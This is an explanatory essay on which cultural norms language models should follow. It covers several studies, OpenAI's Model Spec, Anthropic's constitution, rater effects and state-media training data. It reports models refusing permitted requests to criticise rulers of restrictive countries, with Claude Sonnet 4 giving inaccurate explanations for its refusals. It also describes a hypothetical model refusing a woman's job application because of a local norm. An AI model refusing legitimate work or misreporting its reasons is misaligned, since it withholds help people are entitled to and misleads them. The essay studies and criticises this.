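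| Advising someone who lives under it | "Offer again. She is probably just being polite." | "Your in-laws may object. Here are your legal rights and some ways to raise it with them." |
| Acting on it | The model handles a host's messages and repeats an invitation | The model screens job applications and rejects married women |

A description of a norm should be accurate and identify who holds it. A rule of thumb such as "It is wrong for a wife to work" leaves out who holds the norm, so it sounds like the model's own judgement. If a norm generator passes that sentence to another model, a fact about what people in the town believe can turn into an instruction.

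Good advice depends on what the person wants. A woman who has decided to take a job still needs to know that her in-laws may object, so a model that hid the norm to protect her would leave her less prepared. She might also want to know that her neighbours could be less opposed than they seem, as the men in Riyadh were. But if her husband asks how to stop her, helping him comes close to enforcing the norm, because he lives under it too but she is the one it restricts.

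When a model acts on a norm, it can affect people who never asked it anything. For example, job applicants rejected because of a norm the model applied may never learn why they failed. A model also acts on a norm when it refuses to help. If it won't write a woman's job application because of a norm against her working, it hinders her as a disapproving neighbour would.

### Following the user's community

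One view is that a model should follow the norms of the user's community. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that suggests a night at a bar in a region where people consider drinking unacceptable. The user bears the consequences of that mistake, and a developer on another continent is unlikely to understand local norms better than the people who live there.

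Stanczak and colleagues also make a more general argument from contract theory, the part of economics that studies how people design agreements. They treat training as a contract in which the developer rewards a model for some outputs and penalises others. A complete contract would set the right reward for every possible request and reply, but nobody can write one. Even "no harmful bias" leaves open what counts as harmful, and where. People fill the gaps in their own contracts with social norms, economic incentives and law, and Stanczak and colleagues argue that models need the same support.

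This is a good reason for a model to know local norms, but it doesn't show that the model should comply with all of them. That would require the further premise that a model should do whatever most people in the user's society approve of, which is hard to accept. If most Americans in 1930 disapproved of interracial marriage, as Talkie's completions suggest, then under that premise a model of the time would have had to help prevent such marriages.

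Some people defend the premise by saying that outsiders have no right to judge a society's norms, but that is itself a rule for all societies, and some societies reject it. The defence also treats a society as if it were one person. If 70 of 100 townspeople want wives to stay at home, many of the 70 may be men, who would never have to obey the norm.

Approval does matter for some norms. A guest who expects a second offer may feel hurt without one, so the expectation gives the host a reason to offer again, and doing so takes only a few words. The neighbours' approval does not reduce what the woman gives up by staying at home. Majority approval is therefore a good reason for a model to comply with a norm when this requires little sacrifice and the people who make the sacrifice accept the norm, but a poor reason when some people make sacrifices for a norm that others approve of.

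### A common minimum and whose culture it carries

Another position is that a model should defer to a community's norms except where they conflict with a minimum standard, usually human rights. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on what Meta should allow on its platforms, applies human rights standards to language models in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It relies on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the right to seek, receive and share information. It also cites United Nations principles under which companies should look for ways to honour human rights when local demands conflict with them.

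With a minimum like this, a model would follow the norm about food but would not reject married women's applications. It could still describe the norm about wives and advise a woman on how to deal with it, because neither takes a right away from her. Outsiders can read a written minimum and hold a company to it. Many governments have also signed the treaties, so a developer that relies on them isn't just imposing its own morals.

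Critics object that a universal minimum reflects the culture of the people who wrote it. When the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule, and Saudi Arabia abstained. However, an idea's origin doesn't determine whether people elsewhere have reason to accept it. The people who appeal to a right are often locals in a dispute with their own government or family. For example, a woman who wants a job may care far more about the right to work than any foreigner does.

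The objection is stronger when it concerns interpretation. A right to work doesn't settle whether an employer may prefer applicants who can travel, and whoever decides such cases will draw on their own assumptions. A language model gets many of its assumptions from training. If its examples of right and wrong come from a few countries, it may treat those countries' manners as moral rules.

### When manners look like morals

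Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models*, looked for signs of this in six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, each in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions, for a total of 12.

They first located each model's distinction between right and wrong. They used ETHICS, a dataset of short statements such as "I protected people" and "I beat up people", with labels from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. As a model reads a statement *s*, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, **h**(*s*). Ramezani and Xu used logistic regression, a standard way to sort items into two classes, to find the weights **θ** and β that best predict the labels:

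p(*s* is ethical) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(**θ** · **h**(*s*) + β))

The vector **θ** then points from what the model represents as wrong towards what it represents as right. The method was most accurate on the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, where it classified 82% of new statements correctly.

The researchers then gave the models 1,818 of the NormAd etiquette stories. In one story, which is acceptable in Lebanon, Emily gives her friend Nadia flowers with both hands. The cosine similarity between **θ** and **h**(*s*) shows how much a model represents a story as it represents ethical acts. Ramezani and Xu compared this similarity with two kinds of error. Negativity bias is a model's tendency to reject an act that is acceptable, and positivity bias is its tendency to accept one that isn't:

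negativity bias = log [p(no) ÷ p(yes)]

positivity bias = log [p(yes) ÷ p(no)]

If a model gives "no" a probability of 60% and "yes" 30% for Emily's flowers, its negativity bias is log 2, or 0.69. The table shows how strongly each bias correlates with the similarity to **θ**.

| Model | Negativity bias, base | Negativity bias, tuned | Positivity bias, base | Positivity bias, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
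| Llama 2 7B | −0.30 | −0.29 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| Llama 2 13B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.40 | −0.64 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.50 | −0.70 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.10 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.27 | −0.03 | 0.15 |

Negative numbers for negativity bias mean that a model was more likely to reject an acceptable custom if it rated the custom less ethical. Positive numbers for positivity bias mean that it was more likely to accept an unacceptable act if it rated the act more ethical. The pattern is strong in three of the tuned models and weak or absent in several others, and in four of the six pairs it is clearly stronger after tuning. Ramezani and Xu suggest that tuning may sharpen a model's ethical distinctions and make it more rigid about customs.

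Acceptable customs from North America, Europe and Central Asia were closest to the models' ethical direction, and those from South Asia, Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa were furthest from it. Customs from high-income countries were also closer than those from low-income ones.

The correlations could have a simpler explanation. The stories don't name a country, and without information about where Emily is, a model may rely mostly on its general representation of right and wrong. The second test is more convincing because its 1,227 multiple-choice questions, from CulturalBench, name the culture. Five of the six tuned models represented the correct answers they missed as less ethical than the correct answers they chose. The gap was 0.73 standard deviations for Llama 2 13B but only 0.17 for Llama 2 7B.

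Ramezani and Xu also tried to show cause and effect by adding a multiple of **θ** to a model's activations as it judged the stories. This raised the F1 score of Llama 2 7B by 20%. It also improved the score of Llama 2 13B, with fewer wrong rejections but more wrong acceptances. The same pattern would appear if the change simply made the model more likely to answer "yes". A model that had been rejecting too much would then score better without understanding any culture better. A useful control would be to add a vector that encourages "yes" but is unrelated to ethics.

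The models are small and old, and the tests were all in English. Ramezani and Xu also had no ethical judgements from other cultures for comparison. They accept that a shortage of text about some countries could explain part of the errors, and they propose comparing norms that appear often in training text with norms that rarely do.

The stories are about matters such as dining and gifts, which don't affect anyone's rights. This makes the result awkward for anyone who wants a model to rely on its general sense of ethics. The result is less of a problem for a short written list of rights, because a list can leave out table manners and critics can see what it contains.

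### Several views, separate settings or a fair process

Other positions don't require choosing one set of norms for everyone. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to reflect people's disagreements. It can present the range of reasonable views, answer from a view someone has chosen, or match how views are distributed in a population.

Presenting the range of reasonable views works well when a user wants to understand a dispute. A woman who asks whether wives in her town should work would learn that people disagree, and why. It is less useful to someone who needs to act immediately, such as a host with a guest already at the table. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable, which again raises the question of a minimum standard.

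A model that can adopt a chosen view gives its users more control. A novelist could ask for the opinions of a strict father-in-law, and a religious user could ask for advice within their faith. The risk depends on who chooses the view, since an employer could use the same feature to make a hiring system apply the norm about wives to every applicant.

Matching a population's views is useful for simulating a survey but can be perverse when a model makes decisions. If 30% of people in the town would reject a married woman for a job, a hiring system that matched them would reject 30% of married women who applied, which would reflect local opinion accurately but treat those women unfairly.

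Joel Leibo and colleagues argued in 2024 that what counts as appropriate depends on the setting. People behave differently with friends, family and colleagues, and a model that helps write comedy should behave differently from one that handles customer complaints. On this view, developers need a model to learn what people accept in each setting, and don't need to settle its values for the whole world. This fits etiquette well, since offering food again makes sense at a dinner table but not at a supermarket checkout. It helps less when what people accept in a setting is itself the problem, as in an office where the managers agree that wives should stay at home.

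The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that people who disagree about morality should look for fair principles they could all endorse. He considered three ways to find such principles. People could look for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights. They could also ask which principles they would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, or combine everyone's views by voting or a similar method.

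These routes can lead to different answers. People who didn't know whether they would be husbands or wives would have good reason to reject the norm about jobs, but a vote in the town might keep it. A fair process also needs someone to decide who takes part and which questions to ask. Stanczak and colleagues favour involving a wide range of people in shaping models over time, because no developer can foresee every case at the start.

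The positions conflict less when each is applied to the task it suits. When a model describes a norm, it can report the range of views and how common each is. When it gives advice, it can start from the user's community and own aims. A minimum standard matters most when the model's actions affect other people, especially people who have no say in what it does.

### What the developers have written

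In practice, developers make most of these decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It gives every instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones.

| Level | Who sets it | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the document | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, in the document or in messages to the model | Root |
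| Developer | Companies that build on the model, or defaults in the document | Root and system |
| User | The person chatting, or defaults in the document | All of the above |
| Guideline | Defaults in the document | All of the above, and the context |

Context alone can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Local customs could work the same way. A host who mentions living in Lucknow could, by that alone, change the model's default advice on how to answer a guest who declines food.

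The norm about wives would conflict more with OpenAI's rules. OpenAI promises not to let its models be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion" in any product. Systematically rejecting married women seems to fit that description, though the phrase is open to interpretation. For its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, OpenAI also says that localization should never override any principle above the guideline level. It encourages other companies that build on its models to follow this rule but doesn't require it.

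The rule has an exception for complying with the law, which gives laws more influence than customs. A norm that a town enforces with gossip can't override OpenAI's higher principles in ChatGPT, but the same norm might if the government made it a law. OpenAI says it will be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws, especially where they affect human rights. It also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the document.

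OpenAI has revised the text since October 2025. The summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in its *Model Release Notes* mostly concern teenagers and don't mention local customs.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude was a list of principles from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the model used to criticise and revise its own answers during training. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with an 84-page document that favours broad principles and good judgement over specific rules.

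Judgement suits etiquette because nobody could list every custom a user might ask about. But Shany (2026, *In Claude We Trust?*) calls it regrettable that the new document leaves out an explicit commitment to human rights, since people use Claude worldwide and many states can't or won't regulate it. Users could also cite an explicit right when a model gets a case wrong. Ramezani and Xu didn't test Claude, but their results are another reason to be cautious about relying on a model's judgement.

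### Raters, the public and governments

The people who rate answers during training also influence which norms a model follows. Stanczak and colleagues describe the usual method, in which raters pick the better of two replies and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the first reply's reward minus the second's equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first.

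In a hypothetical example, 90% of Indian raters and 20% of American raters prefer "offer again" to "accept the refusal", and the user doesn't say where the host lives.

| Raters | Prefer "offer again" | Reward for "offer again" minus reward for "accept" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% Indian, 80% American | 34% | −0.66 |
| 50% Indian, 50% American | 55% | 0.20 |

The first group of raters would train the model to advise hosts to accept the refusal, and the second would train it to advise them to offer again. No one's opinion changes between the two rows, so whoever recruited the raters has in effect chosen the norm. If requests stated the host's country, the model could learn a different answer for each country.

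Companies have also asked the public for input. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. According to OpenAI's release notes, its September 2025 update included several improvements based on public input from what the company calls a Collective Alignment process. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI writes that it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape".

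When a company asks the public which norms its model should follow, the company still chooses what to ask and what to adopt, so the participants don't make the final decision. A panel of Americans also can't represent a town in another country. Still, public input can reveal objections that the company's own staff would miss, and it leaves a record that outsiders can compare with the final text.

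Governments can require models to follow certain norms. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission requested comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that secretly train models to distort factual answers for ideological reasons. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the proposal's premise speculative. Unlike the Chinese rules, the American proposal does not state which values a service must support, but deciding what counts as ideological distortion still requires a view about values.

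### Is censored silence a norm?

People in some countries rarely criticise their rulers in public. A program that extracts norms from text might infer that these people consider such criticism wrong. This matters because the Oversight Board's study found that models are less likely to help criticise those rulers.

In March 2026 the Board tested ten models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It sent seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places, all in English and from an internet address in Australia. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board repeated each request five times and collected 13,524 replies. The table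 shows how often the models refused.

| Request | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence or joke about it | 94% | 92% |

Only the requests for criticism show a clear difference. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27.1, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Ten places are a small sample, and the Board chose them by hand.

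The models also differed from one another. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 16% of requests for criticism about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, and Grok 4 Fast refused none. Chinese rules can't fully explain these refusals, because the two DeepSeek models refused 30% and 35% of the requests about restrictive places, well below Claude Sonnet 4. The DeepSeek models did stand out in the opinions they gave, always advising against protests against the Chinese authorities.

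The Board couldn't determine the causes, which might include training text, later tuning or deliberate restrictions. The models' own explanations are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4's explanation was that it couldn't make protest flyers about any political leader, yet it made one every time the request was about Donald Trump or King Charles. Local law doesn't explain every case either. Taiwan permits criticism of its leaders, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about them, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places.

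Models may have refused some requests because of the risk to people's safety. The flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country, where a protester could face arrest, and most models refused to write flyers more often than limericks. The models' opinions also suggest this reason. When they answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive governments.

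A warning about risk is good advice for someone in Bangkok. But a protest can be dangerous and still have good reasons behind it, so "no" is a poor answer to the Board's question. Refusing to write a limerick for someone in Australia, who is breaking no local law, extends Thailand's restriction to a country where it doesn't apply.

Bicchieri's definition helps to distinguish a social norm from a law, because people follow a norm partly because they believe others think they should. If Thailand repealed its law against insulting the king, Thais who still avoided jokes about him because their neighbours would disapprove would be following a norm, while those who started joking the next day would have been avoiding only prison. Many countries probably have both kinds of people, and researchers can't tell them apart from their silence alone. They could learn more from anonymous surveys, from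 methods like the list experiment in Saudi Arabia, or from what people say after they move abroad.

Governments can also add their own text. Waight, Yang and colleagues found in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of training text, matched media that the Chinese state scripts or coordinates. These matches made up 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the share that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched state media.

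To see whether such text matters, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B further on state-coordinated media. With as few as 6,400 additional documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original's nearly 80% of the time. They can't run that experiment on commercial models, but, as they would expect, human raters judged those models' Chinese answers more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than their English answers in 75.3% of comparisons. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT being asked whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China generally isn't considered one, but in Chinese that this depends on the definition.

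The pattern extends beyond China. A comparison of 37 countries found that in those with less free media, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. A later audit of GPT-5.5, which the researchers described on the political science website Good Authority, found the same across 38 countries. These comparisons are correlational, and some local-language answers may reflect what people there think. But the Llama experiment shows that a modest amount of state text can produce the effect without any change in public opinion. A model's praise for a government in the local language is therefore weak evidence that the public shares that view.

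A model's description of such a country could separate what is known from what isn't. For Thailand, it could include the facts that the law punishes insults to the king and that public criticism is rare, and add that private opinion is hard to measure. The Oversight Board also recommends that companies tell users when a legal restriction or government request has affected an answer, and name the country concerned. Social media companies already block some posts only in the country whose law requires it. A developer could similarly block a limerick about the king of Thailand only in Thailand.
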